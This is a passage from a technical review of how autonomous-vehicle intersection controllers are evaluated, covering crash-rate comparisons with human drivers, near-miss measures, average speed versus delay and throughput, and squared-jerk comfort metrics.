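The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, has examined part of this record independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged which a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas. For side impacts and angled crashes, the category closest to intersection crashes, the rate was 61% lower, with an interval from 41% to 74%.

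The 61% from Teoh and colleagues includes crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's 96% covers only crashes with an injury. The gap may mean Waymo's cars avoid severe crashes better than minor ones. Also, nearly half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

The human benchmark matters too. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most and adds crashes to account for the 32% it assumes go unreported, while Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. Without the added crashes, the 404 expected intersection crashes would fall to about 275, but the reduction would still be about 95%. The choice of streets probably affects the result more.

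Even this record is too short for a reliable comparison of fatal crash rates. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles studied by Teoh and colleagues. By the rule of three, that rules out only rates above 0.06 per million miles, and the human rate was lower, at 0.022. At the human rate, the chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash would be 33%. Waymo states that its total mileage is still too low to compare fatal crashes statistically.

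### One average, many places

A single ratio for a whole test can hide large differences between locations. In Teoh and colleagues' study, the crash rate for Waymo's cars was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 3% above in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in about 0.56 million miles. The interval around Waymo's rate there runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, and the human rate is 3.5, so the result gives almost no information about whether Austin is different.

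Simulation can provide enough data for each place. In *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2018) simulated 73 real intersections around Ann Arbor, Michigan, using layouts from a public map. At each one they ran 2,000 random scenes in which an ego vehicle turned left across traffic while buildings close to the road blocked its view. Five other vehicles drove at constant speeds and did not react. Two versions of the controller were tested on the same scenes, one that considered only the vehicles it could see and one that also allowed for vehicles that might be hidden.

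| | Sees only visible vehicles | Also allows for hidden vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intersection with straight roads | 5.75% | 1.40% |
| Median of the 73 real intersections | 5.40% | 1.45% |
| 95th percentile of the 73 | 12.64% | 2.61% |

The 95th percentile is the ratio that only the most dangerous 5% of intersections exceed. For the first controller, it is more than twice the median, which a test at the artificial intersection alone would have missed. Most of this spread is not due to chance. If all 73 intersections had a true ratio of 5.40%, random variation in 2,000 runs would put the 95th percentile at about 6.2%. For the second controller, the same calculation gives 1.9%, so chance explains a larger part of the spread up to 2.61%.

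The number of runs per place makes this comparison possible. Spreading 2,000 runs over all 73 intersections would have given each about 27, and 27 runs without a collision rule out only ratios above 10.5%. The percentages illustrate how to report variation between places, but they don't estimate how often real cars would crash there, because the other vehicles never brake.

### Near misses in place of crashes

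Near misses are more common than crashes, so researchers often count them instead. Measures computed from near misses are called surrogate safety measures. Two common ones are time to collision and post-encroachment time.

Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their speed and path. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) calculates it for crossing paths as d/v, where d is the second vehicle's distance from the crossing point and v is its speed. When two vehicles merge into one lane, the paper divides d by the difference between their speeds. Post-encroachment time is the time between the first vehicle leaving the crossing point and the second vehicle reaching it.

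Suppose car A is 4 m long and its front is 10 m from the crossing point, while the front of car B, on the other road, is 25 m from it. Both travel at 10 m/s. A's rear bumper clears the point after 1.4 seconds and B arrives after 2.5 seconds, so the post-encroachment time is 1.1 seconds. The formula gives B a time to collision of 2.5 seconds at the start and 1.1 seconds when A clears the point, even though the cars were never on a collision course. It therefore measures only how close they came.

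Now suppose B's driver notices A after one second and brakes at 5 m/s². B stops 5 m short of the crossing point, then pulls away at 2 m/s². Because B braked late, the time to collision fell to 1.4 seconds before A was out of the way, even though the post-encroachment time is now 3.8 seconds, which looks comfortable.

Rahmani and colleagues applied these measures to about 2,600 encounters that automated cars from Waymo and Lyft recorded at intersections with a stop sign on every approach. They also calculated the hardest braking the second vehicle would have needed to stop before the crossing point, which is the largest value of v²/(2d) during the encounter. The table gives averages for vehicles on crossing paths.

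| Who crossed first, then second | Post-encroachment time, Waymo data | Post-encroachment time, Lyft data | Required braking, Waymo data | Required braking, Lyft data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 4.08 s | 4.68 s | 0.53 m/s² | 0.61 m/s² |
| Automated, then human | 3.83 s | 3.85 s | 0.69 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² |
| Human, then automated | 5.33 s | 7.35 s | 0.39 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² |

Automated cars left larger gaps than human drivers did when they crossed second. Human drivers who crossed after an automated car needed to brake harder than those who crossed after another human. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that automated cars confuse human drivers, which may create danger. The evidence for danger is weak, because the average braking needed was a gentle 0.88 m/s² and the recordings contain no crashes. An average is also a poor guide to the rare encounters that end in a crash.

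Crash records offer a rough check, because if human drivers often misjudged automated cars, they should hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars. In Teoh and colleagues' data, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, although the interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. Side impacts were also less frequent. These records come from different encounters, and partly from different cities and software, so they do not refute the finding about braking, but they show no sign that it leads to more crashes.

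Near misses are useful for comparing controllers when the same share of them turns into crashes for each controller. If one in 100 near misses becomes a crash, crash ratios of 0.1% and 0.05% correspond to near-miss ratios of 10% and 5%, and a comparison takes about 430 crossings instead of 47,000. But if the share is one in 300 for the first controller and one in 100 for the second, the same near-miss ratios mean that the first controller has a third fewer crashes, despite having twice as many near misses.

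The share of near misses that become crashes is likely to be similar when both have the same cause. In the study of 73 intersections, the controller that ignored hidden vehicles braked abruptly when one appeared, and it collided when it braked too late. Counting hard braking would have exposed the same weakness as counting collisions. The share is likely to differ between human drivers and CAVs under a reservation scheme, which can deliberately send two cars through the same spot half a second apart. Such a gap between human drivers would usually mean that someone had made a mistake, but the danger between CAVs depends on how precisely they keep to their time slots, which can't be judged from the size of the gap alone.

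## Average speed, delay and throughput

A controller can keep its collision ratio low by making cars wait, so papers usually report a measure of efficiency next to it. Wu and colleagues use average speed,

v = (1/N) × Σ L/tᵢ,

where N is the number of vehicles, L is the length of the road (150 m in their test) and tᵢ is the time that vehicle i takes to travel it. They add that a high average speed also means high throughput, the number of vehicles that leave the intersection per hour. That is often false, and average speed can even favour the controller that keeps people on the road for longer.

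### Two controllers on a 150 m road

Suppose a car needs 10 seconds on an empty road. Under controller A, one car takes 10 seconds and another takes 50, while under controller B each takes 20. Both cars set off together, and each keeps a constant speed.

| Measure | Calculation | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | Mean of the cars' speeds | 9 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
| Mean travel time | Mean of the cars' times | 30 s | 20 s |
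| Space-mean speed | Total distance divided by total travel time | 5 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
| Mean delay | Mean travel time minus 10 s | 20 s | 10 s |

Only average speed favours A. Its first car travels at 15 m/s and its second at 3 m/s, and the formula gives both speeds the same weight. Compared with B, the first car is 7.5 m/s faster and takes 10 seconds less, while the second is only 4.5 m/s slower but takes 30 seconds more.

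Space-mean speed avoids this. When all vehicles travel the same distance, it equals the length of the road divided by the mean travel time, so it always ranks controllers as mean travel time does. Traffic engineers distinguish it from time-mean speed, the plain average of the speeds of vehicles passing a point, as a roadside radar would record. Wu and colleagues also use a plain average, but over whole trips. Their measure exceeds the space-mean speed vₛ by σ²/vₛ, where σ² is the variance of the cars' speeds, with each car weighted by its time on the road, so the two are equal only if all cars travel equally fast. For controller A, the excess is 20/5 = 4 m/s.

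Average speed and mean travel time can rank controllers differently even when speeds vary little. The limits on speed and acceleration in Wu and colleagues' simulator mean that a trip takes between 11.7 and 24.6 seconds. In their experiment with discarding some of the training examples, average speeds ranged from 12.06 to 12.26 m/s. An average of 12.06 m/s is compatible with a mean travel time of 12.4 to 13.2 seconds, and 12.26 m/s with 12.2 to 12.8 seconds. These ranges overlap, so even the largest gap in average speed is not enough to tell which controller got its vehicles through sooner.

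### Speed at each time step

Some papers average over moments instead of trips. *DSIP* (2026), a planner for intersections without traffic lights, records the mean speed of the vehicles in the simulation at every logging step. Averaging these values over a run of T steps gives

(1/T) × Σₜ (Σᵢ vᵢ,ₜ / nₜ),

where vᵢ,ₜ is the speed of vehicle i at step t and nₜ is the number of vehicles present. Every moment has the same weight, whether two vehicles are on the road or twenty.

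Under controller A, this mean is 9 m/s for the first 10 seconds and 3 m/s for the next 40, when only the slow car is left. Over all 50 seconds it is 4.2 m/s, well below B's 7.5 m/s, but A has the higher mean if the log stops after 10 seconds.

Short runs are common in tests on recorded traffic. In *SCORP*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) have a planner steer many vehicles at once through recorded scenes of 8 seconds, and calculate average speed as the mean distance covered per time step. In such a test, a car that would wait for 40 seconds looks the same as one that would move off in the ninth second. Their planner averages 8.61 m/s, compared with 8.47 m/s for the best of the four other methods they test. The difference of 0.14 m/s amounts to about 1.1 m over 8 seconds and is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated evaluations, which is about 0.45 m/s for each of the two methods.

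Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Projected Attainable Speed Space* that 30 km/h may be close to the best possible speed in heavy congestion but poor on an empty road. Some benchmarks therefore score a car's speed relative to nearby traffic, but this ignores any empty road in front of the car. Zhao and Huang's measure instead compares the car's speed with the highest average it could reach by closing the gap to the vehicle ahead. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m behind another at the same speed, could average 12.7 m/s over the next 7.3 seconds if it accelerated and then braked at 1.5 m/s². They tested the measure on ten lane changes in a driving simulator, and it tracked travel time closely after they had tuned it to do so. The calculation leaves out vehicles on other roads, which often limit a car's speed at an intersection.

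### Delay

Delay leaves out the part of the trip that no controller could shorten, which makes differences between controllers easier to see. In Wu and colleagues' simulator, the fastest possible trip takes 11.65 seconds. If all vehicles took equally long, average speeds of 12.06 and 12.26 m/s would correspond to delays of 0.78 and 0.58 seconds, so a 1.7% difference in speed would be a 35% difference in delay.

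Delay was the most common measure in Zhong and colleagues' survey, but it has several versions. Stopped delay counts only the time a car stands still. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) reports this as waiting time, separately from delay relative to an empty road. A car that creeps through the last 50 m at 1 m/s has no waiting time, although it needs 50 seconds for a stretch that takes 3.3 seconds at 15 m/s. Controllers that slow cars early so they never stop therefore look much better on waiting time than on delay.

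Delay also depends on the speed assumed for an empty road. *DSIP* uses 50 km/h, at which 150 m takes 10.8 seconds. If the cars in a test never exceed 40 km/h, each has a delay of at least 2.7 seconds even with no other traffic. Delays from different papers are therefore hard to compare, but the choice of speed does not change the ranking of controllers within one test.

### Does higher speed mean higher throughput?

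Throughput is related to speed through density, the number of vehicles per kilometre of road:

flow = density × space-mean speed.

In steady traffic, the vehicles that pass a point in an hour are those that were within one hour's drive of it, so flow equals density times speed. The speed must be the space-mean speed rather than a plain average of the vehicles' speeds. If one car enters every 10 seconds, and controller A gets half of them through a 150 m approach in 10 seconds and the other half through another 150 m approach in 50, then on average 3 cars are on the road, or 0.02 per metre, counting both approaches together. Multiplying this density by the space-mean speed of 5 m/s gives the correct flow of 0.1 cars per second. Using the plain average of 9 m/s gives 0.18, almost twice the rate at which cars entered.

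The formula shows why a higher speed need not mean more throughput, because density can change too. With a demand of 900 vehicles per lane per hour, a controller that keeps traffic at 12 m/s has about 21 vehicles per kilometre on the road, or three on a 150 m lane. A controller that slows traffic to 8 m/s has about 31 per kilometre, or nearly five on the lane. Both discharge 900 vehicles per hour. As long as a controller keeps up with demand, throughput equals demand, and a lower speed only puts more vehicles on the road at once.

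In their experiments, Wu and colleagues varied demand from 300 to 2,100 vehicles per lane per hour and describe average speed as basically unchanged. If all the vehicles entered and left, throughput rose sevenfold while speed hardly changed.

In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025), throughput stays between 55.6 and 56.25 vehicles per minute whatever the share of CAVs, while delay is up to 13.3% lower with CAVs than without them. The paper suggests that the intersection was operating near capacity, its maximum throughput, in every case. But throughput would also be flat if demand were below capacity, because it would then equal demand. Repeating the test with more traffic would show which explanation is right, since throughput can rise only if there is spare capacity.

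Speed and throughput rise together when the number of vehicles is fixed. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a controller on a figure-eight track with 14 vehicles that never leave. Density is constant, so a 10% increase in mean speed is also a 10% increase in flow, and average speed is a sensible reward. In its tests of an intersection that vehicles enter and leave, the same paper excludes inflow combinations totaling less than 1,400 vehicles per hour as trivially low.

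Slower traffic can carry more vehicles per hour if it is dense enough. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) treats a higher average speed as a sign of more efficient flow, but also estimates flow per lane as 3,600 times mean speed divided by mean spacing. This is speed times density, since density is one divided by spacing. Vehicles travelling 30 m apart at 12 m/s give a flow of 1,440 vehicles per hour, while vehicles 15 m apart at 9 m/s give 2,160.

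### Capacity

Speed in the conflict zone affects capacity more than speed elsewhere. If cars cross a 30 m square one at a time, a car 4 m long occupies it for 34/v seconds at a speed of v m/s. This allows 1,059 cars per hour at 10 m/s and 1,588 at 15 m/s. Limits on braking and jerk for comfort reduce these figures.

Average speed is measured over the whole approach, so it can fall while capacity rises. *Cyclic Modulation Control of Multi-Conflict Connected Automated Traffic* (2026) describes a scheme in which arriving vehicles form small platoons and then cross at full speed. The intersection can handle more traffic because vehicles within a platoon follow each other closely. But vehicles must wait for their platoon to form, and with evenly spaced arrivals the average delay grows in proportion to the platoon's size.

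To measure capacity, a test needs more vehicles than the intersection can handle. *Real-time Cooperative Vehicle Coordination at Unsignalized Road Intersections* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lines up waiting vehicles and measures how fast a learned coordinator clears them. At an intersection with one lane per approach, it clears 0.75 vehicles per second, compared with 0.51 for a scheme that lets conflicting vehicles cross one at a time. With three lanes per approach, it clears 1.37 vehicles per second, or about 410 vehicles per lane per hour.

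Luo and colleagues then compared the coordinator with traffic lights in one-hour simulations, using average travel time. The coordinator handles vehicles in batches. With one vehicle per lane in each batch, it was much faster than the lights at demands of 90 to 270 vehicles per lane per hour, but performed poorly from 360 to 450. At 450, demand exceeds capacity and the queue grows for as long as the demand lasts. At 360, demand is still below capacity, but vehicles that arrive at random sometimes arrive in bunches, and each bunch takes longer to clear when there is less spare capacity. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average time to serve one vehicle, where ρ is demand divided by capacity. The wait is about 2 service times at 270 vehicles per lane per hour and 7 at 360. Batching probably lengthens the wait, because new arrivals have to wait until the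 current batch has cleared the conflict zone.

### Waiting outside the measured road

When demand exceeds capacity, the queue can grow beyond the road where the simulation measures travel time. Suppose 900 evenly spaced vehicles per hour arrive at a 150 m lane. Controller C lets only 720 of them through, at 12 m/s, and controller D lets all of them through at 8 m/s. C has the higher average speed, but after an hour 180 vehicles are waiting to enter the lane, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. Including the wait to enter, the mean travel time is almost 8 minutes under C and 19 seconds under D.

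A learning algorithm can discover this loophole. Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, trained controllers for some of the vehicles on a 700 m stretch of motorway with a slip road. When the reward was the average speed per time step, the controller raised that average but reduced inflow and outflow. A vehicle can do this by slowing down just after it enters. The vehicles ahead then have more room to accelerate, while those behind cannot get in and so are not counted in the average.

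Cui and colleagues recommend measuring outflow instead, the number of vehicles that leave per unit of time, because blocking the entrance eventually reduces it. However, outflow cannot distinguish between controllers that all keep up with demand. A simulation can also time each vehicle from when it is due to enter, which would include time spent queuing whether or not the road is saturated.

### Vehicles that never finish

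A vehicle that never finishes its trip has no travel time, so it can drop out of the average. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation*, for example, averages travel time over completed trips only.

Suppose a test on the 150 m road has ten cars and lasts 60 seconds. Controller E gets eight cars through in 15 seconds each and leaves two stuck. Controller F gets all ten through in 18 seconds each. Counting only completed trips, E has the higher average speed (10 against 8.3 m/s) and the shorter mean travel time. If the stuck cars count as taking at least 60 seconds, E's mean travel time rises to at least 24 seconds, well above F's 18. But E's average speed falls only to between 8.0 and 8.5 m/s, which could still be higher than F's. A stuck car's speed cannot fall below zero however long it waits, so stuck cars can lower the average by at most their share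 of the vehicles, here 20%.

*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* counts an unfinished episode as a failure, so stuck vehicles lower the success rate. It averages travel time over the vehicles controlled by learning agents, and this average can be interpreted only alongside the success rate.

Crashes can remove vehicles too. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 ways of training a car to drive through a simulated town. An episode ended if the car crashed, strayed more than 3 m from its lane or got stuck, and average speed was the mean forward speed per episode. The fastest car averaged 21.4 km/h, but completed only 29% of its routes and reached its goal without a collision in 8% of episodes. The paper's proposed method averaged 19.4 km/h, completed 98% of routes and reached the goal without a collision in 97% of episodes.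 Ranking by speed alone would have put the worse driver first, because the average covers only driving before the episode ended.

In a test with many vehicles, deleting crashed cars also makes room for the others, which can then drive faster. But crashes may not noticeably raise or lower average speed. Wu and colleagues' neural networks often crashed on their own, averaging 12.06 to 12.24 m/s. Combined with the hand-written rules, they never crashed and averaged 12.19 to 12.26 m/s.

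### When one approach has to wait

An average over all vehicles can hide that a controller serves one road at the expense of another. Suppose nine cars on a main road each cross a 150 m stretch in 12 seconds, and one car on a side road takes 60 seconds to cover the same distance. Their average speed is 11.5 m/s, higher than the 10 m/s they would average if all ten took 15 seconds. If the side-road car took five minutes instead of one, average speed would fall only to 11.3 m/s, while mean travel time would rise from 17 to 41 seconds.

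Mean travel time is more sensitive to long waits, but it can also favour an unfair controller. If 99 cars each save one second and another loses a minute, the mean falls by 0.39 seconds. Cui and colleagues mention the longest delay of any vehicle as an alternative objective that would prevent such long waits. Reporting this delay and a separate average for each approach to the intersection would show whether a controller's gain comes from making a few people wait.

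An objective that keeps queues short overall can still starve a car, leaving it to wait indefinitely. Luo and colleagues maximise the sum over lanes of queue length times the rate at which vehicles leave, so a lane with ten waiting cars counts ten times as much as a lane with one. The lone car's priority doesn't grow as it waits, only as others line up behind it. Their coordinator avoids starvation because each batch includes a car from every lane that has one.

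Zhong and colleagues point out that first come, first served, the usual fair alternative, gives an approach with more lanes a larger share of the intersection, because only the car at the front of each lane can book a slot. The rule can also slow everyone down, since a single car from a side road can break up a platoon on the main road. They describe a simulation of a main road with five intersections in which traffic lights did better than first come, first served at all but low demand. In a simulation of downtown Austin, however, replacing the lights with first come, first served cut total travel time by more than half. The suggested explanation was that drivers there could avoid intersections with long delays by taking parallel streets.

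### The length of the measured road

A given delay lowers average speed less when the speed is measured over a longer road. Suppose cars travel at 15 m/s and lose 5 seconds at the intersection under one controller and 2 seconds under another. Over 150 m, their average speeds are 10 and 12.5 m/s, a gap of 25%. Over 1,000 m, they are 14.0 and 14.6 m/s, a gap of only 4%, although the difference in delay is still 3 seconds.

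A road that is too short, by contrast, cuts off the queue, so some of the waiting isn't counted. Stopped cars take up about 7 m each, so a 50 m lane holds only seven. In their test with three lanes per approach, Luo and colleagues count time only within 100 m of the centre. At a demand of 450 vehicles per lane per hour and a capacity of 410, each lane's queue would grow by about 40 cars in an hour. Those cars would need 280 m, so most of them would be outside the measured area.

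### When average speed is a fair measure

Average speed is practical because it requires only the times at which each vehicle enters and leaves, without an assumed empty-road speed or a separate capacity test. If two controllers face the same arrivals on the same road, and every vehicle enters and finishes, neither gains from missing vehicles. If travel times also vary little between vehicles, average speed is close to space-mean speed, and a reversal like the one between A and B is unlikely. Cui and colleagues accept that with constant inflow, average speed, outflow and delay should all rank controllers in the same order. However, outflow would often produce a tie, since controllers that keep up with the same inflow discharge the same number of vehicles.

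Wu and colleagues' test meets several of these conditions. All controllers use the same road, and the minimum speed keeps any car from being stuck for minutes. Because of that minimum, however, average speed can't be used to identify a controller that would leave cars standing on a real road.

Comparing controllers across different levels of demand is harder. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020) includes a reward that multiplies average speed by an estimate of demand. This gives 5 m/s at 1,200 vehicles per hour the same reward as 10 m/s at 600, although there is no traffic-based reason to treat them as equal. It is safer to compare controllers at the same demand and repeat the comparison at several levels up to capacity. Space-mean speed can be reported each time without collecting more data, because it uses the same entry and exit times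 as average speed.

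## Squared jerk: formula, units and computation

Two cars can cross an intersection at the same average speed even if one brakes gently and the other in sudden jabs. To record the difference, Wu and colleagues calculate discomfort as

J = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σₜ jᵢ,ₜ²,

where N is the number of vehicles and jᵢ,ₜ is the jerk of vehicle i at time step t. In a simulation, jerk is the change in acceleration from one step to the next, divided by the length of the step.

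Zhang and colleagues instead use an integral over the time a vehicle spends in the conflict zone:

½ ∫ j(t)² dt.

The factor of ½ simplifies the algebra and does not change which motion is best. More importantly, the integral, unlike the sum, weights each squared jerk by how long it lasts. Multiplying the sum by the length of the time step gives approximately the integral without the ½. The sum is in m²/s⁶ and the integral is in m²/s⁵.

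### Dependence on the time step

The sum grows when a simulator divides the same motion into shorter steps.

| Motion | Sum, 0.1 s steps | Sum, 0.05 s steps | Integral, 0.1 s steps | Integral, 0.05 s steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerk of 1 m/s³ for 2 seconds | 20 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Acceleration jumps by 1 m/s² in one step | 100 | 400 | 10 | 20 |

Halving the time step doubles the number of steps in a period of constant jerk, so the sum of squared jerk doubles while its integral over time stays the same. If acceleration jumps by 1 m/s² in a single step, the computed jerk also depends on the step length. It is 10 m/s³ with 0.1 s steps and 20 m/s³ with 0.05 s steps, so the sum quadruples and the integral doubles.

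If acceleration changes by Δa at a constant rate over d seconds, the integral of squared jerk is Δa²/d. If acceleration jumps within a single time step, d is the length of that step, so the integral grows without limit as the step shrinks. In a real car, the brakes and the engine determine d. *Comfortable Priority Handling with Predictive Velocity Optimization for Intersection Crossings* (Puphal, Probst and colleagues, 2019) gives an average of 0.4 seconds to build up full braking and 0.8 seconds to build up full engine acceleration. If braking of 3 m/s² builds up over 0.4 seconds, the integral is 22.5 m²/s⁵ for any short time step. If the same braking starts in a single step, the integral is 90 m²/s⁵ with steps of 0.1 s and 180 m²/s⁵ with steps of 0.05 s.

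The time step can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose one controller causes a jerk of 1 m/s³, alternating in sign, for 12 seconds, and another causes a single jump in acceleration of 1 m/s². With steps of 0.1 s, the controller with the jump has the lower sum of squared jerk (100 against 120). With steps of 0.05 s, it has the higher sum (400 against 240). The ranking by integral also reverses, because the integral for the controller with the jump rises from 10 to 20 while the other stays at 12.

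Wu and colleagues assume that vehicles obey the commanded acceleration exactly. A vehicle can therefore switch from accelerating at 3 m/s² to braking at 3 m/s² within one step, which is a jerk of −60 m/s³ and adds 3,600 to the vehicle's sum of squared jerk. Their results table lists discomfort without units. It ranged from 109 to 137 for vehicles that combined the neural network with hand-written rules, and from 11 to 24 for those that used the network alone.

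With steps of 0.1 s, a score of 137 over a 12.3-second trip corresponds to a root-mean-square jerk (the square root of the mean squared jerk) of about 1.1 m/s³. A single jump in acceleration of 1.2 m/s² per vehicle would give the same score, and so would one switch from full acceleration to full braking for every 26 vehicles. If the program didn't divide by the time step when it calculated jerk, the root-mean-square jerk would be ten times higher. Comparisons within the table hold either way, but its values aren't comparable with those of a paper that uses a different time step.

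### What squaring does

Squaring stops positive and negative jerks from cancelling. When a driver brakes and then releases the pedal, the jerks add up to zero, but their squares add up to a positive number.

Squaring also makes the optimisation easy to solve. Zhang and colleagues fix a vehicle's position, speed and acceleration at both ends of the conflict zone. The motion with the least squared jerk then follows a formula with six constants, which the six fixed values determine. The absolute value of jerk would not give such a simple solution because its slope changes abruptly at zero.

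Squaring makes large jolts dominate the sum. One step with a jerk of 10 m/s³ counts as much as 100 steps of 1 m/s³. In a simulated motorway crash in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026), jerk peaked at 41 m/s³, so a single 0.1 s step at the peak would count as much as 168 seconds at 1 m/s³. The paper's comparison table covers only the three seconds before the impact. In a simulator that does not model impacts, a crash adds nothing to the sum.

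One very high score can still dominate the average over vehicles. If 99 vehicles score 10 and one scores 3,600, the mean is about 46. *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (2018) compares medians across episodes because cars that drift off the road produce large outliers. The median in the example would be 10, which describes the typical passenger's ride but doesn't reflect the one bad ride.

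### Mean, peak and share of time

Other measures give different answers for the same motion. The table compares two ten-second trips, simulated in steps of 0.1 s.

| Measure | One step at 10 m/s³, otherwise no jerk | 1 m/s³ throughout, alternately positive and negative |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared jerk | 100 m²/s⁶ | 100 m²/s⁶ |
| Root-mean-square jerk | 1 m/s³ | 1 m/s³ |
| Mean absolute jerk | 0.1 m/s³ | 1 m/s³ |
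| Peak jerk | 10 m/s³ | 1 m/s³ |
| Share of time above 0.9 m/s³ | 1% | 100% |

The sum of squares is the same for both trips. The trip with the jolt scores better on mean absolute jerk and the share of time, and the other trip scores better on peak jerk.

Mean absolute jerk barely reflects how abruptly acceleration changes. Increasing braking from zero to 3 m/s² at a constant rate adds 3 m/s² to the integral of absolute jerk, whether it takes 0.1 seconds or 3 seconds. The integral of squared jerk is 90 m²/s⁵ if the change takes 0.1 seconds and 3 m²/s⁵ if it takes 3 seconds. Puphal and colleagues use absolute jerk in their planner's cost function but evaluate its driving by peak jerk.

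*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) defines peak jerk as the largest absolute value of jerk at any moment. A trip with ten equal jolts therefore has the same peak jerk as a trip with one such jolt. In *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Font and colleagues (2025) require the peak to stay below 0.9 m/s³, a limit from a study of a self-driving shuttle bus.

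The share of time depends heavily on the threshold. At 3 m/s³, which Puphal and colleagues treat as acceptable to most passengers, the share in the right-hand column would fall from 100% to zero.

Squaring gives extra weight to large jerks, but some algorithms use a penalty that gives extra weight to small ones. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses a penalty of (|j|/150)^¼ for a jerk of size |j|, where 150 m/s³ is the largest jerk the simulated car can produce, by going from braking at 4 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s² in one step of 0.04 s. The penalty is 0.32 for a jerk of 1.5 m/s³ and 1 for a jerk of 150 m/s³, so the larger is about three times the smaller. Squaring would make it 10,000 times the smaller. An algorithm trained with the fourth-root penalty therefore gains more by removing a jerk of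 1.5 m/s³ than by halving one of 150 m/s³.

### Trip length and standing still

The sum usually grows with the length of the trip. A car that drives the same way over 300 m as over 150 m has twice the sum. Wu and colleagues use the same 150 m road for all controllers, so road length doesn't bias their comparison, but a car on a 400 m approach would tend to score higher without driving any worse. A car that gets stuck halfway has a low sum because it has driven less.

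Dividing the sum of squared jerk by travel time removes the effect of trip length, but it also lowers the measured discomfort when a car waits. A ten-second trip with a sum of 100 has a root-mean-square jerk of 1 m/s³. If the car then stands still for 40 seconds, the sum stays at 100, but the root-mean-square jerk falls to 0.45 m/s³.

This problem affects Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 simulated routes for systems that drive from camera or other sensor data. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), its comfort score is the share of one-second segments in which acceleration, jerk and rotation all stay within limits from human driving. A stationary car meets all these limits. Across eight driving systems, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent standing still.

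After Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected errors in the code, the correlation was still 0.66. They then divided each route into 100 stretches of equal length and calculated the share without a violation, which cut the correlation to 0.06. A car no longer gains by waiting, but a violation now counts against more stretches when the car is moving fast, because half a second covers 5 m at 10 m/s and 1 m at 2 m/s.

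Segment length also matters. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same benchmark's score as the share of individual readings within the limits. If one of the 20 readings in every second exceeds a limit, 95% of the readings are comfortable but none of the one-second segments are.

### Noise and filtering

Simulated accelerations are exact, but measured ones contain errors, and calculating jerk amplifies those errors. Suppose a car drives at constant speed and each acceleration reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². With readings every 0.1 s, the error in jerk has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1/0.1 = 1.4 m/s³. Over 12 seconds, the squared errors add up to about 240, more than any score in Wu and colleagues' table, although the car's true jerk is zero. With readings every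 0.05 s, they add up to about 1,920, so taking readings more often can worsen the score.

Calculating jerk from positions is even more sensitive to errors. The traffic-light study uses drone recordings from Athens with 25 positions per second. If each position had an independent error of 1 cm, the error in jerk would have a standard deviation of about 700 m/s³.

Researchers therefore smooth the data first. Puphal and colleagues average jerk over half a second before they take the peak. A jump of 1 m/s² in acceleration then appears as a jerk of 2 m/s³ for half a second, whether the simulator uses steps of 0.1 s or 0.05 s. Smoothing largely removes the dependence on the time step, but the score now depends on the window length. With a one-second window, the same jump would appear as 1 m/s³.

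A jerk value depends on the time window used to calculate it. Feng, Bao and colleagues (2017), in *Can vehicle longitudinal jerk be used to identify aggressive drivers?*, found a 99th-percentile jerk of 2.6 m/s³ in recordings of everyday driving. According to de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, Feng's team smoothed acceleration with a one-second window and then measured its change over 0.3 seconds.

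If the smoothing was a plain moving average, the measured jerk for a driver who went from no braking to 2.6 m/s² would be 2.6 m/s³ whether this took 0.1 or 0.7 seconds. The true jerk would be 26 m/s³ in the first case and 3.7 m/s³ in the second. De Winkel and colleagues warn that such filters may have removed jerks that passengers would find uncomfortable, so they tested jerks of up to 15 m/s³ in their own experiment.

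The 99th-percentile figure is therefore a poor standard for judging unfiltered simulator output. With steps of 0.1 s, a change in acceleration of only 0.26 m/s² between steps gives a jerk of 2.6 m/s³. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving* (Zainudin, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) associates comfortable driving with jerk below 1 m/s³ and calculates jerk at every 0.05 s simulator step. To stay below that limit, a car must change its acceleration by less than 0.05 m/s² per step.

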